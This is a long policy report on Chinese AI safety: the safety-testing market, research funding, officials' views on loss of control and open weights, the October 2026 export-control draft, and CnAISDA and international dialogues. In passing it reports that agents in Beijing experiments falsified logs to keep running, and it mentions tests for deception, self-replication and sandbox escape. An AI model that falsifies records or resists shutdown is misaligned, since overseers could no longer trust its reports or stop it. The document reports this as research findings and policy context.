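Safety companies depend on customers instead of donors, so the charity rules matter less to them. Much of their business comes from the CAC's filing system for public chatbots. A writer for ChinaTalk posed as a student start-up for the article *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for help with a filing. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the review to take about four months and offered a full refund if the regulator refused.

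Many local governments give subsidies or computing credits only to companies that have filed a model, and some of these awards are worth more than a million yuan. A start-up may therefore pay for a filing mainly to qualify for them. The seller needs to know what the regulator accepts, but does not need to discover anything new about the model.

Larger companies offer technical services as well as help with paperwork. RealAI sells adversarial testing, content filters and monitoring after release, and also publishes research on interpretability and loss of control. It would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. BotSmart tests for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge other models' output. Baidu, ByteDance and the games company NetEase have built similar services, often from their older cybersecurity products. Fangcun AI, which assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1, is in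 the same market.

BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk considered the numbers inflated. They are also inconsistent, because BotSmart gives an annual growth rate of 22.3 per cent, but reaching 242 billion by 2028 would require about 28 per cent. Some demand may also disappear, since a start-up that builds on an open model already on file has less testing to pay for.

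As long as the CAC checks mainly for forbidden content, most customers will want help with that. One exception is Zhipu AI, which has said it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. This is much closer to what Western safety researchers do. ChinaTalk expects more of this work if regulators start to hold companies liable for what their agents do, because a list of banned words is little help in judging an agent that can make payments.

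### A graduate's options

Computer science graduates in Beijing who want to work on loss of control over AI are still expected to get a "real" job eventually, according to Corvino's essay in ChinaTalk. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in China, he writes, it is "more of a hobby". He bases this on people he met while living in Beijing, not on a survey.

A doctorate is the most obvious way to start a career in the field. Of the 28 key research groups in Concordia AI's July 2026 survey, 20 were at universities. Corvino calls the doctoral track underfunded, but it provides a supervisor and a recognised title. It also favours questions that can produce a paper within a few years. That may be one reason Chinese researchers publish so many benchmarks and jailbreak methods, although Western universities reward the same kind of work.

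State institutes can offer more computing power and a route into standards work. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, but it also develops the InternLM models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models too, and safety staff at both compete with model builders for money and computing power. At a ministry's think tank, a graduate would mostly study what officials have to decide soon. Less immediate risks can get lower priority as a result, as when CAICT ranked loss of control below chatbot data leaks.

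An AI company would probably pay a graduate better, but a job on its "safety" team might have little to do with loss of control and could mean years of censorship work. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says that complying with the CAC's rules takes a lot of employee hours, the overwhelming majority of them spent on political and social content.

Concordia AI offers full-time work on frontier risks, but it has few posts and its income is not public. Its staff need to produce work that companies, standards committees and foreign readers can use, so surveys, tests and practical guides suit them better than a theoretical project that might take ten years and fail.

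The graduate could start a new group, but the main state funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), gives grants through registered host institutions. Under the NSFC's application rules for 2026, a researcher whose employer is not a registered host needs the consent of a registered host and a written contract with it. Even then, the researcher may apply only for general projects and the basic grant for young scientists. Applicants also need either a doctorate, a senior title or recommendations from two senior scientists in the field. A founder without university connections could therefore be unable to get either foreign donations or state grants.

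Western non-profits sometimes pay young researchers to spend years on an idea that neither governments nor AI companies consider important. Corvino argues that government attention cannot fully replace such organisations, though he also thinks China's state-backed institutions do important work. The risks of models that a laboratory uses only internally are probably one neglected subject. The CAC's filing system does not cover these models, so safety companies have no filing work to sell, and laboratories have little reason to ask for outside scrutiny.

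### State money that the essay leaves out

Corvino's claim is about independent organisations and does not mean that China spends nothing on safety research. The NSFC, which funds all the sciences, has a 2026 budget of 41.86 billion yuan (CGTN, 2026), nearly three times what Chinese donors gave to science in 2023. Jin reports in *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* that the foundation will support more than 69,560 projects this year, about 31 per cent more than last year, and that the number in a programme for young researchers rose by half.

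At least one NSFC programme is close to AI safety. According to its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), the programme aims to fix deep learning's poor robustness, poor interpretability and heavy dependence on data. Better interpretability could help researchers find out whether a model is hiding something. But the foundation mainly wants mathematical theory, new AI methods and applications in science, and also hopes to strengthen China's position in technological competition. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* likewise encouraged uses in biology and materials science. A safety researcher could probably win a grant by presenting a project as interpretability, but would have to compete with applicants who have no interest in safety.

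Policy scholars can also apply for state grants. In June 2026, NYU Shanghai (2026) advertised NSFC grants for research on AI's effects on the economy and society, including governance and global cooperation. Neither this call nor the interpretability programme is one of the two grant types open to researchers without a registered host. That restriction strengthens Corvino's point about independent groups, although the grants weaken any broader claim that Chinese safety research has no funding.

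Company spending is harder to judge. Companies pay for safety teams, outside tests and the employee hours Sheehan describes, but he gives no sum. Adding this spending to the total would make Chinese "safety" funding look much larger, but most of the increase would be spending on content control.

### Money, belief or permission?

EconoTimes pointed out that the available figures do not show how much money independent groups receive. The claim that they have "basically no money" may well be true, but nobody has measured it. Concordia AI's newsletter listed "AI safety funding" among the topics of its 15 October 2026 issue, ten days after Corvino's essay.

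Some evidence supports his view that there is no lack of concern. An older Sixth Tone article reported that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Tsinghua's Xue Lan had signed a call for a third of AI research funding to go to safety. In the same article, Concordia AI said that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, so the call came well before much of the money arrived.

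The rival explanation is that too few people in China think the danger is real. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many Chinese. Kendra Schaefer partly disagrees in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A funder with that attitude might pay for better safeguards but see no reason to fund research on whether to slow down.

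Budgets also reflect what the people who set them care about. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the Chinese state committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures in about eighteen months. A tiny part of that would pay for a large safety programme. Chinese billionaires could also give to a university safety centre, and Corvino says one or two of them would be enough. Such gifts should be politically acceptable now that Xi himself speaks of keeping AI under human control. Although the laws explain the lack of foreign money well, they do not explain why Chinese donors have shown so little interest.

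Funding alone could not guarantee an independent field. Hasmath and Hildebrandt write in *The Future of Philanthropy in China* (2025) that the state generally does not tolerate non-profit networks that form outside its own framework. Corvino expects Beijing to keep out large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepts the case for addressing AI risks. For small independent groups, getting official permission is therefore probably as serious an obstacle as getting money. Universities and state institutes already have that permission, so they could expand their safety work quickly if officials or donors gave them more money.

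## What Chinese experts and officials say about loss of control, open weights and slowing down

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have warned that AI could escape human control and even wipe out humanity. Officials now mention loss of control too, but they usually put political stability and cyberattacks first. They also support open-weight models, and in September 2026 they rejected an American proposal to slow AI development.

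### Who calls loss of control urgent

Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a March 2024 interview with Concordia AI, he said that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao said in June 2025, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Both men's statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

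Zhou Bowen has used calmer language. In March 2026, for example, he asked the standards group WG9 to anticipate frontier risks. But his laboratory's tests for deception and self-replication have produced more evidence than either man's warnings.

Chinese diplomats have talked about loss of control since 2023, when UN ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi closed his July 2026 speech in Shanghai by calling on his audience to "improve measures to guard against loss of control" (translated in Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster cites Matt Sheehan's caution that "control" here means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue. Xi presumably also meant the state's control over the technology, so the phrase is only moderate evidence that he shares Zeng's fears.

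### Why others think it is distant

Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, but Chan writes that they believe progress is still far from the point where it could run out of control. They have limited computing power and have progressed more slowly than the leading American companies. Policymakers also seem to think that point is far off, which fits CAICT's decision to rank loss of control below chatbot data leaks.

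Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported similar views from executives and investors in an article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic in September 2026. An investor in two Chinese language-model developers said AI safety hardly ever came up at investor meetings. One executive said that DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build artificial general intelligence but assume that an American company will do so first. He thinks that company will then have to answer the ethical questions.

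That is a poor reason to neglect the agents that Chinese companies already sell, even if it may justify putting off questions about superintelligence. In the Beijing experiments described earlier, agents that were not superintelligent falsified logs to keep running.

### Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026

On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI in China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC manages. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, his main worry was that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. In its summary of the problem, David Cowhig's translation blog said that AI can now produce varied, human-sounding arguments so cheaply that someone could flood a country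 with them.

Cyber threats came second. Chen wrote about AI that finds flaws in systems and writes software to exploit them, and about foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect state data and trade secrets. He also complained that countries leading in AI could cite national security to restrict technology and build closed systems.

Thorbecke pointed out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China podcast, thought that Chen had addressed some existential risks. The two readings are compatible if Schaefer meant dangers such as AI-made weapons, which Cowhig includes in his summary.

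Chen's ministry deals with espionage and subversion, so his priorities are unsurprising, and the science ministry may not share them. But his proposal was broader than his ministry's work. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the essay, which came shortly before Xi met Trump, was also a signal to Washington that the two sides could talk about AI.

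Events that month also help explain why cyberattacks rank so high. Calif, a security company in California, used AI to build a hacking tool that could take over a WeChat account within seconds. The victim would see only an incoming call from a contact. About 1.4 billion people use WeChat each month, relying on it for messages, payments and business, so an attack could steal data and spread false rumours. Calif did not release the tool, and WeChat's owner, Tencent, fixed the problem.

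### The case for open weights

Support for open weights is partly a response to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that Chinese developers make up for some of this disadvantage by letting programmers around the world improve their models.

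Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model without waiting for its developer. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so better software is valuable.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so his company had to be open to enter that market. Openness has brought users. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese base model, according to Trivium China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that a Japanese state programme helped to fund one such derivative, Rakuten AI 3.0, whose configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

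Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, sees the adoption of Chinese models abroad as a way to spread Chinese rules. He and a co-author argued in June 2026 that countries which adopt these models would "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. That may be too optimistic, because a developer who downloads Qwen can ignore Chinese standards.

Sovereignty is probably the argument for open weights that matters most to officials. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. A Chinese ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off.

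Webster disagrees with the many foreign readers who took Xi's July call to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise to keep releasing models, because the wording goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Xi's next point in the speech was about risk awareness and control. In Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source*, Schaefer also expected stronger controls on the release of open models, but she was surer than Webster that China would not abandon open models.

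### Security worries and tiered governance

Gu also told the roundtable that nobody can recall published weights and that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where modified copies go.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that open weights posed little danger. The engineer said that few people have the computing power to run the best Chinese models on a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. Four weeks later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. A criminal group can rent computers, however, and can do serious damage without threatening the whole country.

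Webster examined what might make Beijing stop open-weight releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state can already trace anyone who tries to reach large numbers of people on Chinese platforms. He finds a cyber threat more plausible, but notes that China was already vulnerable to skilled attackers before these models existed. Proof that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might also change officials' minds. Even then, he writes, they could order developers to remove dangerous training data and still let them release the weights.

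Several legal scholars want to treat models differently according to their risk. At the same roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- basic and general-purpose open-source technology, which developers would file with a regulator;
- strategic and frontier technology, which would need a security assessment and fall under export controls;
- core technology that affects national security, which developers could not publish at all, or only within strict limits.

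Huang Li would add a negative list based on what a model can do. Developers could not publish the weights of any model that could teach someone to make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or that would help an attacker find security flaws. This is closer to what safety researchers want than Chen's broad categories, but it depends on reliable tests for those abilities, and China does not yet require such tests.

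The idea has spread beyond law journals. By late July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the logic to ordinary readers. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a standards body had also begun to draft rules on how developers release and reuse open models. The outlet does not name the body, but it may be TC260.

Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The talks covered both open and closed models, and any restrictions might apply only to future ones. Webster analysed the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

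### What the October 2026 export controls cover

The commerce and science ministries published their proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The table gives the main AI provisions.

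| Proposed treatment | Main AI technologies or activities |
| --- | --- |
| Export prohibited | Models trained on "core data"; AI that is very good at malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself; frontier agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Licence required | Weights, source code and designs of frontier models; most models trained on "important data"; tools that find software flaws; the most capable agents; new AI chip designs |
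| Automatic licence | Open-source releases of restricted technology; use of a model on the provider's own servers abroad; joint research across borders |
| No licence | Access through a website, app or programming interface; small versions on a user's own device; technology that is already public |

"Core data" is data whose leak could do particularly serious harm to politics, the economy or society, and "important data" is the category below it. A model trained on important data would be exempt from that entry if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and the developer met some further conditions.

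Model size is likely to matter more than training compute at first. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cited estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations, while four models had more than two trillion parameters. One of the four, Kimi K3, falls outside the proposal because its weights are already public, but the proposal may cover its successors.

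Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. This requirement has applied since 16 October, but the rest of the rules were still in draft on 17 November, two days after the consultation closed. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) confirms that registration also covers the proposed additions outside AI. A company must register when, for example, it sells technology abroad, licenses weights to a foreign user or passes into foreign ownership. ChinaTalk connects the ownership rule to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

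Open-weight releases would probably continue under the automatic licences, and AI Safety in China headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". The ministry suggested that a company could report an export and proceed immediately, but Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days.

The middle part of the scheme is weaker than Chen Bing's proposal. He wanted a security assessment before anyone published a frontier model, but an automatic licence may not require one. None of the AI entries that Colville lists covers Huang's main worry, that a model could help make biological or chemical weapons. The ministries did propose banning the export of certain methods for modifying pathogens, but that is in the biomedical part of the list.

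The proposed ban on AI that escapes sandboxes or copies itself would turn two loss-of-control risks into a legal test, but it would apply only at the border. A Chinese laboratory could still build such a system, use it internally and sell it to Chinese customers. This limit would be odd if the ban's main aim were to prevent loss of control, since a system that can break out of its sandbox is dangerous to its Chinese users first.

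A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls aimed to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", The Straits Times reported. According to ChinaTalk, the entries on frontier models and chips mainly protect intellectual property, while those on training data and cyber capabilities mainly protect state security. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can cut off open models without actually doing so. All of these motives could be real. The proposal gives officials a record of what leaves the country and a way to delay a future model, whichever motive becomes more important.

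### Replies to Dario Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading American laboratories to slow the development of frontier AI. He wanted the United States to keep its lead over China in the meantime by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and to act against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a competitor's. He called China an authoritarian country that could misuse AI, but urged Washington to try to agree on international limits with it.

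China's foreign ministry answered two days later. A ministry representative accused American AI executives of spreading stories about a threat and provoking confrontation and unfair competition, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed a Washington Post report. State media questioned Amodei's motives. China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". A Global Times column described it as part of a cold war playbook for holding back Chinese AI and shutting China out of global rule-making. An unnamed expert told the same paper that Amodei risked turning a shared safety problem into a contest in which one side must lose.

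Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, answered more carefully, telling Olcott and colleagues that she was deeply worried and disappointed. She said Chinese safety experts wanted to work with Americans on frontier risks, but after Amodei's essay there seemed to be less room for cooperation than they had expected. In her view, his linking of safety to national security would make any joint work harder. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, similarly complained that Americans add political pressure when they claim that Chinese models owe their progress to distillation.

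Xiao's objection is the most useful of these because she accepts that the risks are real but rejects the terms. The terms look poor from Beijing's side, since China would be asked to agree to limits while it was behind and to accept fewer chips. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to a slowdown on equal terms. But the ministry's reported reply included no terms that China would accept, so it is not evidence that China would agree to one.

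The Insider also presents Chen Yixin's essay as a response to Amodei, but it probably wasn't one. Chen's essay appeared only a day after Amodei's, and The Business Times found that it didn't mention the calls to slow down.

Chinese officials have not always objected to more caution in America. In July 2026, Wang Lei of the foreign ministry complained that Washington left AI governance to a handful of companies that release powerful models with cybersecurity risks, Colville reported in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*. Xi told a BRICS summit on 13 September that AI governance should rest on consensus. Both statements suggest that Beijing objects largely to who makes the rules.

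At least one prominent Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems. Most people in China's AI industry have little reason to support a pause. Chan notes that Chinese companies are trying to speed up to close the gap. A person familiar with regulators' thinking told Olcott and colleagues that strict controls would not serve China's interests while it was still catching up.

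American researchers also disagree about whether to present chip controls as a safety measure. Zilan Qian argued that doing so damages the cause of AI safety in China. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replied that the controls do make AI safer and that their supporters explain them badly. Xiao's reaction supports Qian's point about how Chinese experts receive the argument, but it does not show whether fewer chips in China would reduce the risk.

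### Is China serious about AI safety?

Foreign analysts disagree partly because they rely on different evidence. MIRI's memo is almost entirely a collection of statements. It cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would create an obvious danger that everyone ignored, and Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also cites an Economist article that described the 2024 Party plenum as Xi's clearest signal of concern.

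These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss AI risks, but they do not show what China would give up for an agreement. MIRI also wants a halt that requires China as a partner, and it collected only "promising signals", so the memo includes nothing from the investors and executives who rarely think about the subject. The memo was published in April 2026, before the rejection of Amodei's proposal.

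Carnegie researchers have relied more on documents and tests. In their Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, Sheehan and Singer treated the second AI Safety Governance Framework's warning about the misuse of open-source models as a significant step in itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which grew out of similar research, welcomed Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, partly because the laboratory used British evaluation software. But it reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. It concluded that frontier safety came second to development and growth.

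Chan relies mainly on regulations and official warnings. He sees "limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially cyberattacks and runaway AI. He advises each government to start by recognising what the other fears.

Schaefer is more confident that China takes AI risk seriously. Her best evidence is the amount of regulation Beijing is planning and Xi's July call for new laws and risk-monitoring systems. But plans are weaker evidence than rules in force, and the government has been promising a national AI law since 2023. Schaefer thinks a major incident could end China's support for open releases, but that officials would withhold information about what had happened, as she believes they did with COVID-19.

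A sceptic can answer all four by pointing to the models themselves. In July 2026, *Risk and reward*, a syndicated column in DT Next, argued that the planned open release of Kimi K3 showed that Beijing treated AI as a normal technology and was not especially worried even about hacking or bioweapons. The columnist also offered a more cynical explanation. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, open models take business from American companies, and if one causes a disaster, the backlash will still hurt those companies most. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in SaferAI's tests, which also supports the sceptic.

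The column appeared before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, before Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training, and before the October proposal. These events make it harder to claim that nobody in China is worried, but the first two were company decisions that no public rule required.

### Speeches, voluntary documents and binding rules

| Evidence | Legal force in late 2026 | What it covers |
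| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches by Xi and Ding, Chen's essay | None | Loss of control, reckless competition, political security |
| Company commitments of December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing, frontier research |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |
| Filing and testing of public chatbots | Binding | Mostly forbidden content |
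| Rules on AI companions | Binding | Mainly minors and users in crisis |
| Registration of listed technology exports | Binding | Transfers abroad |
| Export ban on AI that escapes sandboxes or copies itself | Draft | Transfers abroad |
| Standard for agent safety | In preparation; planned as mandatory | AI agents |

China does more than talk about AI safety. Its binding rules are sometimes strict, but they mostly deal with content, consumers and exports. None of the rules in the table requires laboratories to test a model for resistance to shutdown before using it internally. The evidence that China takes loss of control seriously still consists mainly of speeches, voluntary documents and research.

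A speech by Xi carries more weight than the table shows, because ministries look to his words for instructions. The 2024 plenum called for AI safety oversight, and TC260 released its first framework two months later. But the plenum's call has not led to a law in more than two years, so Xi's speech may lead only to another voluntary document.

Officials may also be waiting on purpose. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans, who are about six months ahead, would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block a release or require new safeguards. This plan is sensible for dangers that appear only in the most advanced models. It helps much less if someone finds a dangerous use for a model that a Chinese company has already published, because officials could stop the next release but could not withdraw that model.

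## The China AI Safety and Development Association and talks with foreign counterparts

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives foreign governments and AI safety institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but most talks still happen elsewhere. Scientists meet at private dialogues and at the yearly conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI visits American companies, and the Chinese and American governments have discussed AI alongside trade since September 2026.

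### How CnAISDA came about

The United States was due to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy specialists told Chinese contacts that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese scientists and policy experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

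The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that different parts of it, which he does not name, competed to control the new body. The industry ministry was an obvious candidate, since two of the eight eventual members belong to it. The government chose an association of existing organisations, which meant that no ministry had to lose. By then the network had held its first meeting, without China. CnAISDA appeared three months later, at a side event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

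Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of the association, begin their account earlier. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Invitations to the Bletchley summit, and a 2023 statement on extinction risk that some Chinese experts signed, made the subject more respectable in China. The two accounts are compatible, since the experts had wanted something like the association for years and the prospect of exclusion gave officials a reason to agree.

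Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global governance, which is a different motive from fear of AI. The name may also reflect a compromise. In English, "safety" comes before "development", but the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and calls the body a "research network".

### Members, leading figures and the reported tie to the NDRC

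The China Center for Information Industry Development is the most unusual of CnAISDA's eight members. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and also works for the military industry, but it has done little on international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to argue for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

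Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its three best-known figures are all at the university: the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who also advises the State Council from outside government.

All three had contacts abroad and access to officials before CnAISDA existed. Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mostly by raising the standing of such people and their institutions. In 2026 Sheehan still found it unclear whether CnAISDA had any power beyond what its members already had.

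CnAISDA's place in the state is also uncertain. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. Sheehan says he and others were told that the association is under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, though not formally part of the government. This is second-hand, but it fits the agency's unpublished task of coordinating AI policy across ministries.

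If CnAISDA's tie to the NDRC is real, its experts would have a fairly short route to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Washington and led the Chinese side in the September 2026 AI talks. He Lifeng used to run the NDRC, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. The tie would not prove that anyone uses this route.

### How it differs from the British institute

Britain built its institute as a new part of government. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. CnAISDA's experts work for its member institutions. Comparing the two by headcount or budget is therefore misleading, because the members do the expensive work of testing models and would continue it if the association closed.

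Unlike CnAISDA, the British institute itself tests models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also does research, for example on safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and its secondary function was to advise the government.

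CnAISDA is a network built from existing organisations, as are the institutes in Canada, France and India. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, while many of the newer institutes deal mainly with bias, privacy or harmful content. This focus makes it a natural partner for talks with the British institute. It would be a less equal partner in joint testing, because it would have to ask one of its members to run the tests, and that member would decide what to share.

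### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Leading participants have included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua from the Chinese side, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the Western side. Participants attend as individuals and cannot commit their governments.

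Each meeting ends with a joint statement:

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
| --- | --- |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurances from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment, red lines that outsiders can verify, and more research on controllable systems |

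Shanghai AI Laboratory now tests for most of the dangers on the Beijing list and has adopted the term "red line". This overlap suggests that the dialogues helped spread a common vocabulary. It is weak evidence that the dialogues led to the tests, because Western companies and institutes were testing for many of the same dangers and Chinese researchers read their work.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is older and narrower in scope. Since 2019, Fu Ying's institute and the Brookings Institution in Washington have brought Chinese and American specialists together to discuss AI and national security. In 2024 the two sides published a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is modest but useful, since the two governments may one day have to explain an AI accident to each other, and the Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security".

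Human control over weapons, the dialogue's longest-running concern, has also come up in official diplomacy, notably in the 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. By then, Fu and her American counterparts had been discussing limits on military AI for years, which may have made the idea familiar to both governments. However, military officers on both sides would have known without outside experts that automatic launch was dangerous.

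Unofficial talks continued in 2026. Chinese think tanks and technology companies met American counterparts in the weeks before the September summit between Xi and Trump, according to Olcott and colleagues. Xiao Qian's institute at Tsinghua took part. Participants told the reporters that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping control, but their rivalry made it harder to agree on guardrails. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down then soured the mood among the Chinese participants.

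Professors have agreed on red lines since 2024, but the involvement of companies was more promising because developers decide how to train and test their next models.

### The Shanghai conferences and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai combines a trade fair, a diplomatic forum and a safety conference. Singer and colleagues called the July 2025 conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They suggested watching how seriously China's top leaders treated frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

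The results were mixed by the two measures that Singer and colleagues had chosen. Senior leaders paid attention to safety, as Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and spoke of balancing development with security. The company safety commitments were voluntary and incomplete, and DeepSeek was missing from that month's second round. Concordia AI also held a day-long safety forum, where speakers included Bengio and Russell.

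Li's main proposal was a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is broader than safety, and Beijing presents it as a way to share AI technology, help developing countries build their own capacity and coordinate rules. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, about fifteen months after Li's speech, which is quick for an international organisation.

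Ratification completes China's own step, but the organisation's influence on frontier AI will depend on who joins and what they let it do. A body that trains officials and supplies computing power could help poorer countries without ever examining a dangerous model. The organisation is also slightly at odds with China's stated preference for the United Nations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated after the September summit that the UN should have the central role in AI governance.

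The 2026 conference included Xi's call for human control, Concordia AI's updated risk monitor and Fudan's report on access to AI. Foreign visitors could therefore leave with quite different impressions, depending on which sessions they attended.

Xi repeated the phrase almost word for word to Trump four months later, when they met in Shenzhen. Repetition by the top leader is a signal to Chinese ministries as well as to foreigners, and it helps Chinese officials discuss loss of control with Americans without seeming to adopt a Western worry.

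### Concordia AI's visit to the United States

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Politico first reported the visit on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised the story the same day. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly.

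Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

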